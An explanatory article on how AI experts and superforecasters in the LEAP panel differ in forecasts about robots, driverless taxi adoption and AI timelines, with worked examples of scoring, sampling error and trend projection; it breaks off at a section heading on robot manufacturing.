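# Expert and superforecaster predictions about robots: why they differ and what the difference means

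## Who the forecasters are and what they are asked

AI experts and superforecasters have answered the same questions about when robots and self-driving vehicles will reach given levels of ability. The experts build AI systems or study the economics or policy of AI. The superforecasters earned that name by scoring high on accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, regardless of what they know about machines. The survey that most often compares the two groups is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, has run it roughly once a month since June 2025. Each round, called a wave, has five or six questions, usually on one theme. The theme in spring 2026 was robots.

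### The panel

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), forecasters have earned the title "superforecaster" in one of two ways. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of the ACE tournament, which the US intelligence services' research agency ran in the early 2010s. Good Judgment Inc adds others who do very well on its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. The questions in the tournament and on the site were largely geopolitical.

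Some people would finish in the top 2% by luck alone, so the group's continued accuracy in later years is important evidence of skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites 2015 work by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But many robot questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, and the contests hardly covered robots.

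LEAP's experts got in on reputation, with no test of their forecasting. The institute wanted the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI, and it drew up lists in four fields:

- Computer scientists came mainly from the most-cited authors of AI papers and the lead authors of top-reviewed papers at two big machine-learning conferences.
- Economists came from citation rankings, a standing panel of prominent economists and, later, conferences on AI.
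- Industry staff had contributed to leading AI models or worked at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- Policy researchers came from 62 think tanks and think-tank programmes, at first five from each, picked at random.

Invitees could also nominate others, and the institute prompted them to name two people they expected to disagree with.

| Group | Number at launch |
|---|---|
| AI policy researchers | 119 |
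| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry staff | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| **All experts** | **339** |
| Superforecasters | 60 |
| Members of the public | about 1,400 |

Nobody outside the institute can say how many of the 339 panelists are roboticists, meaning people who research or build robots, because the four fields do not list them separately. Some evidence suggests the number is small. The search for highly cited computer scientists covered 42 topics, including earthquake warning and mineral prospecting, but not robotics. It did cover reinforcement learning and computer vision, which roboticists use. The industry list included Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Anduril, which makes military drones, but industry was the hardest field to recruit from, with 57 people taking part out of 1,640 names. Panelists can also skip questions on which they hold inside information, and several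 have, so a Waymo engineer might well skip a question about driverless taxis.

The institute weights its expert answers to correct for differences between the people it invited and those who replied. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with risks from AI, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Correcting for this left the main results roughly unchanged. The weights also adjust for age, experience, gender, education and continent, and give each of the four fields a quarter of the total. They could not correct for a shortage of roboticists, and economists and policy researchers together carry half the weight in any "expert" figure.

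In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey and the median expert spent 44, although experts are paid twice as much. Superforecasters also wrote longer rationales, the explanations that panelists attach to their forecasts. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from differences in time spent rather than in knowledge.

### Two ways of asking when

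A question about timing can fix the date and ask the forecaster for a probability or a quantity. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, 112 people have forecast whether a commercially available, general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, and together they put the chance at 74%. LEAP's first wave asked for a quantity, the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that driverless vehicles will provide in 2027 and in 2030. Panelists gave three numbers for each year: a low figure with a 25% chance that the truth would be below it, a median that the truth was equally likely to be above or below, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the truth would be above it.

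The other way is to fix the probability and ask for the date. Forecasters give the years by which they think there is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the event will have happened.

Both kinds of answer come out of the same set of beliefs. Take an invented milestone: a company sells a robot that can unload the dishwasher in a home it has never seen, with no human help. Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, hold these views of the chance that it has happened by the end of each year:

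| By the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 2% |
| 2030 | 30% | 20% |
| 2033 | 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 75% | 65% |
| 2050 | 85% | 75% |

Each row shows the forecasters' probabilities for a fixed date. For 2030, Ana says 30% and Ben says 20%. Each column shows when a forecaster reaches a given probability. Ana reaches 50% at the end of 2033. Ben is then at 40% and gains 25 points over the next seven years, so he reaches 50% in the autumn of 2036. They are ten points apart in every row, but their dates are almost three years apart at 50% and ten years apart at 75% (2040 and 2050). The same difference in probability produces a larger gap in dates when a forecaster's probability rises slowly.

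Something like this shows up in real answers. In the wave that Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, panelists forecast the length of software task, measured in skilled human time, that AI would complete 80% of the time. For the end of 2026 the medians were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Asked when AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more, the same groups said 2030, 2028 and 2037. The second question reaches further ahead, which must explain part of the spread, but a reader who saw only the dates would think the groups far more at odds than one who saw only the hours. (The superforecasters were the faster group here.)

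Forecast dates are also hard to interpret because some milestones may never arrive. In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this happens at all, the median date was 2050. Someone who held both beliefs would see a 40% chance of it happening by 2050 (80% of 50%) and would not reach even odds until some years later.

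### What a group median hides

To report what "the median expert" thinks, the institute weights the experts' answers, puts them in order and takes the middle one. A few extreme answers barely move a median, which is the reason for using it. But it doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Five people who answer 2033, 2034, 2035, 2036 and 2037 have the same median as five who answer 2027, 2029, 2035, 2060 and 2090.

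LEAP's early results are closer to the second case. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Across the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to individuals' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. The expert and superforecaster medians can differ by only two or three years while forecasts within each group span decades.

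Public summaries of medians leave out even more detail. An earlier wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the institute's blog post for omitting nuance that the full report contained. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but its advice to read past the headline figure is sound.

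### Deciding what happened

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether a forecast was right. The criteria for the ride-hailing question specify the evidence to use (credible reports, such as the larger companies' financial reports), the cut-off dates (January 1, 2028 and January 1, 2031) and, as a fallback, a ruling with input from at least three outside specialists in self-driving vehicles. On the Metaculus question about the $20,000 robot, one factor listed in favour is that many robots already cost less than that. The price condition is therefore probably easy to meet, and the forecast depends on what counts as "general-purpose" and as learning from video.

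Loose wording can make the forecasts on a question unusable. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, warns of "100 people forecasting 100 different questions" in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP had to drop a question on AI in school classrooms from its analysis because panelists had read it in opposite ways.

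When no outside record can settle a question, the institute settles it by polling the panel. For one such question, forecasters predicted what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The moderate scenario includes robots that can find their way around any American home and load a dishwasher as fast as most people. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to pick "rapid". That figure is a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress. The institute confused the two in its first write-up and corrected the error in a later version.

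Forecasters also need a base rate to start from, meaning how often or how fast similar things have happened before. The set of past cases it comes from is the reference class. For ride-hailing, the institute supplied a starting share of 0.27%, based on Waymo's roughly 36,000 paid rides a day out of about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips. How fast forecasters should expect that share to grow depends on the reference class, which could be Waymo's own recent growth or the spread of earlier technologies. The choice is wider still for household robots, because smartphones spread much faster than dishwashers did, and there is no rule for deciding which of them a dishwasher-unloading robot resembles.

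### Scoring a forecast

LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

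Ana gave the dishwasher robot a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and Ben gave it 20%. If the robot arrives in time, Ana scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and Ben scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, so Ana wins by 0.15 because the lower score is better. If it does not, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.04, so Ben wins by 0.05.

Squaring the distance rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a cautionary example of a simpler rule, which scores people by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely does best, on average, by saying 100%, whereas under the Brier score they do best by saying 70%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". LEAP also uses a proper rule for quantities. It penalizes a forecaster's low figure more for being too high than for being too low, and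 the high figure more for being too low than for being too high.

One result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If no robot arrives by 2030, Ben gets the better score, but Ana also thought that was the more likely outcome. The fairer test is calibration, which means checking whether about 30% of the events to which Ana gives 30% happen. That takes many questions. Suppose Ana gave 30% and Ben gave 20% to each of a long series of unrelated events whose true chance was always 30%. Ana's average lead would be only 0.01 per question, and it would take more than 300 questions to distinguish that lead from luck by the usual standard of two standard errors. There are far fewer robot milestones than that, and they are related, since one advance in robot hands could bring several of them forward together.

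Forecasts for 2030 can't be scored in December 2026 because their outcomes aren't known yet. The ride-hailing forecasts for that year need data up to January 2031, and those for 2027 can't be scored until 2028. A yes-or-no question can close early if the answer is yes, as it would if the robot went on sale next year, but a no has to wait for the deadline. The questions that close early are therefore mostly about milestones that were reached, and scoring only those would favor whichever group had expected robots sooner.

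## How large the differences are

LEAP's spring 2026 wave covered robotics, but a search did not find the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions the wave in its write-up of the next one but gives no numbers from it, though the institute's online explorer of LEAP forecasts may include them. It is therefore unclear whether experts expect household or factory robots sooner or later than superforecasters do. The other waves include one question about a robot already in commercial use, the driverless taxi, and many questions about software, medicine and data centers that show how the two groups usually compare.

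### Driverless taxis

LEAP's question about the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips dates from the summer of 2025 and counts cars of "SAE Level 4" or above. SAE International is an engineering body that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car needs no human ready to take over, though it may work only in certain areas or conditions. Murphy and colleagues report these forecasts for 2030:

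| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Middle half of individual forecasts | 10% to 40% | 3% to 25% | 5% to 29% |
| Typical panelist's low and high figures | 8% and 35% | 4% and 20% | 5% and 20% |

The median expert expected a share two and a half times as large as the median superforecaster did. Superforecasters also expected a smaller share than the public did.

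The gap of 12 percentage points between the two medians amounts to a fairly short delay, because the driverless share is growing so fast. To rise from 0.27% in late 2024 to 20% in 2030, the share has to grow by about 115% a year. To reach 8%, it has to grow by about 83% a year, and if it continued at that rate after 2030, it would pass 20% about a year and a half later. Growth usually slows as a market fills up, so the delay might be somewhat longer, but it would still be closer to 18 months than to a decade.

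The typical forecaster in each group also considered the other group's median plausible. The typical expert's low figure was 8%, the same as the superforecasters' median, meaning that the expert saw a 25% chance that the share would be below 8%. The typical superforecaster's high figure was 20%, the same as the experts' median. Many people gave forecasts closer to the other group's median than to their own group's. A quarter of superforecasters gave a median of 25% or more, and a quarter of experts gave one of 10% or less.

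The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With their median of 20% for 2030, this implies an odd path in which the share more than triples every year until 2027 and then grows by about 40% a year. The superforecaster Dan Mayland assumed that the share would roughly double each year, and forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. His 2027 forecast was far below the experts' median, but his 2030 forecast was close to it and more than twice the superforecasters' median.

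Panelists explained their forecasts in writing, but Murphy and colleagues sorted the explanations by whether the forecast was high or low rather than by group, so the explanations can't be used to tell why superforecasters as a group gave lower forecasts. People with high forecasts pointed out that the technology already works on public roads and that Waymo was more than doubling its business every year. One expected a feedback loop in which more cars on the road produce more data, which makes the cars safer. People with low forecasts recalled years of broken promises about self-driving cars. They also argued that each city needs its own laborious adjustments, down to single intersections, so success in Phoenix doesn't easily carry over to Boston.

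Waymo's growth supports the highest forecasts less than it may seem to. If Waymo's share exactly doubled every year from late 2024, it would reach about 1.6% in 2027 and 13% in 2030. The 2030 figure lies between the two groups' medians, but the 2027 figure is less than a quarter of the median expert forecast of 7.3%. An expert with that forecast must have expected growth well above doubling or large-scale entry by other companies. The starting figure covers only Waymo, so a large Tesla fleet, for example, would add to it.

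### Could the gap be luck?

Even if experts and superforecasters in general held exactly the same views on a question, the medians of the two groups surveyed would differ slightly, because they depend on who happened to answer. A different 60 superforecasters, for example, would have given slightly different answers. A gap is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than this sampling error would usually produce.

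Take the invented dishwasher robot again, now with a full panel. The 280 experts give dates that average 2033, and the 60 superforecasters give dates that average 2036. Within each group the dates have a standard deviation of 8 years, which means, loosely, that answers tend to lie about 8 years from their group's average. The standard error of the gap, roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce, is

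$$8 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{280}} \approx 1.14 \text{ years}$$

The three-year gap is 2.6 times as large as that. If the groups held the same views, a gap at least this large would turn up in fewer than one survey in 100, so it is reasonable to conclude that their views differ.

Now suppose opinion is more scattered, with some panelists saying 2028 and others 2070, so that the standard deviation is 15 years. The standard error rises to 2.1 years, and the three-year gap is only 1.4 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in six. A reader who sees only the headline "experts 2033, superforecasters 2036" cannot tell which of the two cases applies.

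Most of the sampling error comes from the superforecasters, who are the smaller group. In the 8-year case, doubling the number of experts to 560 would reduce the standard error only from 1.14 to 1.09 years, while doubling the number of superforecasters to 120 would reduce it to 0.87. To measure the gap more precisely, the institute would do better to recruit more superforecasters than more experts.

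Averages of dates are also sensitive to extreme answers. One superforecaster answering 2300 would make the average of 60 people more than four years later. Murphy and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney U test, which depends only on the order of the answers, so 2300 has no more effect than any other late date.

The test works by pairing every superforecaster with every expert. With 60 and 280 people there are 16,800 pairs. If the groups hold the same views, the expert should have the earlier date in about half of the pairs, or 8,400, and the standard deviation of that count is

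$$\sqrt{\frac{60 \times 280 \times 341}{12}} \approx 690 \text{ pairs}$$

where 341 is the number of panelists plus one. By the usual standard of about two standard deviations, the expert has to come earlier in about 9,750 pairs, or 58% of them, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Real waves are about this size. The second had answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

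Murphy and colleagues express the size of a gap as Cliff's delta. If each expert is paired with each superforecaster, delta is the share of pairs in which the expert gave the higher figure minus the share in which the superforecaster did. It is 0 if neither group tends to give higher figures and 1 if every expert's figure is higher than every superforecaster's. The 58% threshold corresponds to a delta of 0.16.

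On the driverless share of trips, delta was 0.45 for 2027 and 0.37 for 2030, both well over twice the threshold. This means a randomly chosen expert gave a higher figure than a randomly chosen superforecaster almost three times in four for 2027, and a little over two times in three for 2030. The experts' low and high figures also tended to be higher. For each of the six comparisons (three figures for each of two years), chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 surveys. The groups were further apart on 2027, which is useful because the outcome of that forecast will be known first.

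The test accounts only for chance in who answered. It treats the panelists as independent random draws, although the institute chose the experts for their reputations and let some of them nominate others. Murphy and colleagues also ran their tests on unweighted answers, while the medians they report for experts are weighted. The weights made little difference to the main results, so this mismatch is unlikely to matter for a gap as wide as the one on driverless taxis, but it could change the result in a borderline case.

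### Uncertainty within a person and disagreement between people

A gap between the two groups can be too large to be due to chance and still be small compared with the spread of opinion within each group. Murphy and colleagues provide one way to measure that spread. They found a roughly even split between individuals' own uncertainty and disagreement among individuals.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Ana thinks the driverless share in some future year will be either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. Ben thinks it will be either 2% or 14%, again with equal chances. Ana's average is 20% and both of her values lie 10 points from it, so her variance, the average squared distance, is 100. Ben's average is 8%, his values lie 6 points from it, and his variance is 36. The uncertainty within a person is the average of the two variances, which is 68. Ana's and Ben's own averages each lie 6 points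 from their joint average of 14%, so the disagreement between them is 36. The total is 104, of which 65% is uncertainty and 35% is disagreement. In general, for $n$ people with averages $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$,

$$\text{Total variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of everyone's averages. If Ana and Ben talked until they agreed on a central estimate, the disagreement would vanish, but each could still be as unsure as before about what will happen.

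Real panelists give only three figures for each date, so Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's figures, average the curves into one "pooled" distribution, and split its variance. They have to assume a shape for the curve, and that assumption matters most for outcomes below a panelist's low figure or above the high one. The pooled distribution describes the range of opinion, and they caution that it is not necessarily the most accurate forecast that could be built from the panel's answers.

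In forecasts of the driverless share in 2030, individuals' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance among experts and 52% among superforecasters. The rest was disagreement between people, so superforecasters disagreed with one another about as much as experts did, relative to their own uncertainty. Among the public, uncertainty made up only 34% of the variance and disagreement 66%, because people gave fairly narrow ranges around very different estimates.

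The split between each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement among experts can change with the forecast date. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the standard deviation of the experts' pooled distribution grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Individual experts were less sure about the later years, but disagreement among them grew even faster, so the share of the variance due to individual uncertainty fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. On the driverless question, that share was 53% for both 2027 and 2030.

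Whether a panelist is an expert or a superforecaster explains only roughly 6% of the variance in the taxi forecasts, even though the groups' medians are 20% and 8%. This estimate gives the two groups equal weight and treats each group's forecasts as a bell curve. Each median is 6 points from their midpoint, so the difference between the groups contributes a variance of 36. The spread within the groups contributes about 560, based on the middle halves of the pooled distributions that Murphy and colleagues report, which run from about 7% to 46% for experts and from 3% to 25% for superforecasters. The estimate is rough because the real distributions are lopsided.

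### A survey with robots in its scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the groups on the speed of AI progress in general, as part of a separate survey on how AI will affect the US economy. Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, each defined by what AI will be able to do. Rapid progress includes physical tasks. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 (Swedroe, *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*).

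In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement describes the probabilities as rather similar across the groups. AI experts and the public were somewhat more inclined to expect rapid progress. Superforecasters leaned towards slow progress, and were also the most cautious of the three groups on driverless taxis.

Karger and colleagues define "expert" differently from LEAP. Their AI experts work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and economists are a separate group, whereas LEAP's expert median gives economists a quarter of the weight. Swedroe writes that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress, but Klement labels the scenario results as estimated probabilities. This suggests that 61% is the average probability economists gave to those two scenarios combined, not the share of economists who expect them.

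The expert and superforecaster groups were small. Klement counts 27 industry specialists, 25 policy experts and 38 superforecasters, alongside 69 economists and 401 members of the public. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a guess, the standard error of the gap between the 52 AI experts (industry and policy combined) and the 38 superforecasters would be 4.3 points. A gap of less than about eight points could then easily be due to chance.

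Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret as a disagreement about robots, because each scenario combines robots with many other things. A respondent who expects excellent software but clumsy robots has no scenario that fits. A scenario can also make strong assumptions about robots. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that even the slow scenario in a similar LEAP question is too optimistic about household robots to serve as a baseline. The survey is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters are more cautious about AI progress overall, and almost no evidence of how large the gap on robots is.

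### How often the groups disagree

The gap on driverless taxis is unusually large. Murphy and colleagues compared experts and superforecasters on 68 forecasts from the first three waves, using only questions where it is clear which answers mean faster progress. There were 14 such questions, but most covered several dates and many asked for low, median and high figures. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%.

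Those percentages are about 47, 18 and 3 forecasts. Six of the 18 in which superforecasters expected slower progress come from the taxi question, because its low, median and high figures all differed for both years. The three in which they expected faster progress all come from the question on drugs that AI helped to discover, and all are for 2040. The 21 differences therefore cover a handful of topics, each counted several times. Superforecasters also expected AI to use less electricity and to have less effect on society.

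Forecasts differed less often between fields than between experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers with one another and found a significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), against 31% for experts and superforecasters. Chance alone would produce about 5%. These groups are smaller than the full expert panel, so the test could have missed modest differences. Even so, economists and AI company staff gave strikingly similar forecasts, given their reputation for seeing AI very differently.

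Later waves kept to the same general pattern. In the fourth, at the end of 2025, experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the direction varies a good deal from question to question:

| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters |
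|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Summer 2025 | 20% | 8% |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of US sales of recently approved drugs in 2040 | Aug–Sept 2025 | 25% | 45% |
| Worldwide capacity of very large data centers at the end of 2030 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
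| Year when three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | Nov–Dec 2025 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Apr–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year of artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | Apr–May 2026 | 2050 | 2047 |

The gap in the data-center row could be due to chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For the drug row, Murphy and colleagues put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at under 1%. The institute's summary of the spring 2026 wave doesn't include a test like this for the last two rows, so the two-year lead on software and the three-year lead on general intelligence could be partly sampling error.

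The table gives little evidence that superforecasters are optimistic about software but cautious about anything physical, a pattern that would suggest they expect robots much later than experts do. Superforecasters were much more optimistic than experts about a new drug, which has to pass through laboratories, trials on patients and a regulator, all of which are slow and physical. The two groups agreed about data centers, which are as physical as anything in the table. Driverless taxis are the only clear case of a physical technology on which superforecasters expected much less, and that gap could have its own cause, such as the long record of failed predictions about self-driving cars.

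The taxi question contrasts most sharply with the software question, because superforecasters were the most cautious of the three groups on taxis but the boldest on eight-hour software tasks.

The two groups almost agreed about the end of 2026, so the gap in their dates comes from different views about later growth. Going from about 3.5 hours to eight takes only a little more than one doubling. The superforecasters' median allows at most two years for it, and the experts' median allows up to four. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and that METR, which produces the measure, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Compared with that jump, both medians imply a marked slowdown after 2026, and the experts' implies a much sharper one.

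Timing may also explain some of the contrast. The taxi forecasts date from summer 2025 and the software forecasts from spring 2026, and in between, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI more than experts did. On both occasions, the institute asked the panel how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17.

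Across the panel, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest outcome in 2025, and by spring 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century", as experts did. If superforecasters revised their views on driverless taxis to the same extent, the gap between 20% and 8% is out of date.

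## How superforecasters arrive at a date

Superforecasters tend to start with a base rate and only then consider what is special about the case. Psychologists call the first step the outside view and the second the inside view. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster took the inside view and reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another took the outside view and noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. A forecaster can get a rough starting probability only from the second observation.

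Some evidence links the habit to accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues used software to look for such comparisons in forecasters' written explanations from a decade of US intelligence tournaments, and found that the more accurate forecasters made more of them. But the software is crude, since it was trained on 200 explanations and relies on words such as "average" and "last". The questions also closed within weeks or, at most, a little over a year, and only 4% of those in the 2019 tournament were about technology, so it is much less clear how well the method works for predictions about robots in 2030.

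Superforecasters date a robot milestone in six steps: they read the resolution criteria, choose a reference class, take a base rate from it, project the trend to the deadline, adjust for the particular case, and check everything that has to go right. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a similar sequence. Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate forecaster in a recent RAND tournament, gets a base rate from historical data, then builds quantitative models.

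### Reading the question

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who expected driverless cars to provide 17.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, explained his reasoning in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. He began by making sure that he and the question writers meant the same thing by "ride-hailing" and checking whether SAE International had changed its definition of Level 4, since a new definition could change the answer even if the cars stayed the same.

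He then compared how the institute had calculated its starting share of 0.27% with how it would settle the question. The starting share covers only Waymo, which is fairly open about its numbers. The final answer may also depend on Tesla, Uber and Lyft, and he could not be sure they would be as open.

Sometimes a question's criteria almost determine the forecast. LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mayland found that Clay waits at least two years after publication before recognizing a solution. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025, so he put the chance at 2%, regardless of how good AI might become at mathematics.

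### Projecting the trend

For the taxi question, Mayland looked at how quickly other technologies had spread. Their use often follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off, and he judged that driverless taxis were near the beginning of the steep part. He took a growth rate of about 100% a year from Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis. Starting from 0.27% at the end of 2024, three doublings give 2.2%, his forecast for the end of 2027, and six give 17.3%, his forecast for the end of 2030.

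The same calculation can run backwards, from a target share to the growth it requires. If the share is $s_0$ at the end of 2024 and $s$ at the end of 2030, the yearly growth rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{1/6} - 1$$

| Share at the end of 2030 | Multiple of 0.27% | Growth needed per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 63% | 17 months |
| 10% | 37 | 83% | 14 months |
| 20% | 74 | 105% | 12 months |

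The highest target is four times the lowest, but the doubling times differ by only about five months. Two forecasters who nearly agree about Waymo's growth can therefore give very different shares for 2030. (These rates are for the share at the end of the year. For the share to average 20% over the whole of 2030, it has to grow slightly faster, by the 115% a year given earlier.)

Constant growth can't go on forever, because the share can't exceed 100%. In the simplest S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, growth slows as the share $s$ approaches a ceiling $K$. The quantity that grows at a constant rate is the ratio of the share already taken to the room left:

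$$\frac{s}{K - s}$$

If this ratio doubles every year, the share nearly doubles each year at first and then grows more slowly. The ceiling could be 100% of trips, or much lower if driverless cars never work well in snow or many cities keep them out.

| End of | Constant doubling | S-curve with a 100% ceiling | S-curve with a 30% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
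| 2030 | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| 2033 | 138% (impossible) | 58% | 25% |

The three paths are almost the same in 2027, so data up to then will be of very little use for estimating the ceiling. By 2030 the choice of curve matters, and by 2033 it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

Mayland's figures have two problems with dates. The institute labels its 0.27% as the share for the last quarter of 2024, but Murphy and colleagues show that it comes from the number of rides Waymo reported in April 2025. The question also asks about trips in the whole of 2030, and the average share for the year would be lower than the share at the end of it. Using the yearly average lowers his 17.3% to about 13%, as noted earlier, and starting the doubling in April 2025 lowers it further, to about 10%. With both corrections, Mayland's growth assumption supports a forecast much closer to the superforecasters'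 median of 8% than to the experts' 20%.

### Adjusting for the case

Mayland next did a pre-mortem, in which he imagined that his forecast had turned out badly wrong and asked what would have caused it. The forecast could have been too low if regulators were relaxed and Elon Musk turned many existing Teslas into driverless taxis at once, or too high if an accident led to a backlash from regulators. One year without growth would remove one of the six doublings and halve his 2030 figure, to 8.6%.

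He also suspected that optimists had not thought enough about factories, capital and permits. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. Its abilities grow faster than companies can put them to use, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one regulator after another. He guessed that this was why his 2027 forecast was so far below the experts' median. But his final numbers simply follow the doubling trend, so either his reasons for going higher and lower cancelled out or he thought the trend already reflected them.

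Another LEAP panelist, whose group Murphy and colleagues do not give, calculated how many cars the trend requires. Starting with 1,500 Waymo cars and multiplying the fleet by 2.3 a year, the panelist got 104,000 cars at the end of 2030, which would provide 18% of trips if the number of rides per car stayed the same. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* puts the fleet at about 3,000 in early 2026, when the company was giving 500,000 paid rides a week. That is about 24 rides per car per day, the same as in the panelist's calculation, so growth has come from adding cars. A fleet of 104,000 would be about 35 times as large as the one in early 2026.

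More cars may not bring proportionally more rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that the company may be positioning cars for new areas.

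The last step is to check everything that has to go right. Take the invented dishwasher robot again. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that some laboratory has a robot that can do the job in unfamiliar homes by the end of 2028. If that happens, the forecaster sees a 60% chance that a company can make the robot safe and cheap enough to sell, and if that happens too, a 70% chance that it goes on sale before the end of 2030. The chance that all three happen is

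$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

Each step has at least a 50% chance, but the milestone has only about a 20% chance. People who consider only whether the robot will work in a laboratory will be too optimistic.

Multiplying the probabilities can also make a forecaster too pessimistic. The forecaster has to estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, and success at one step often makes the next more likely. A robot good enough for unfamiliar homes probably needs little human supervision, which makes it cheaper to run. If the forecaster forgot this and used 40% for the second step, the answer would fall to 14%. The calculation also leaves out other routes, such as a laboratory succeeding in 2029 and a company starting sales within months, so the forecaster has to add their chances.

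### How fast factories could build robots

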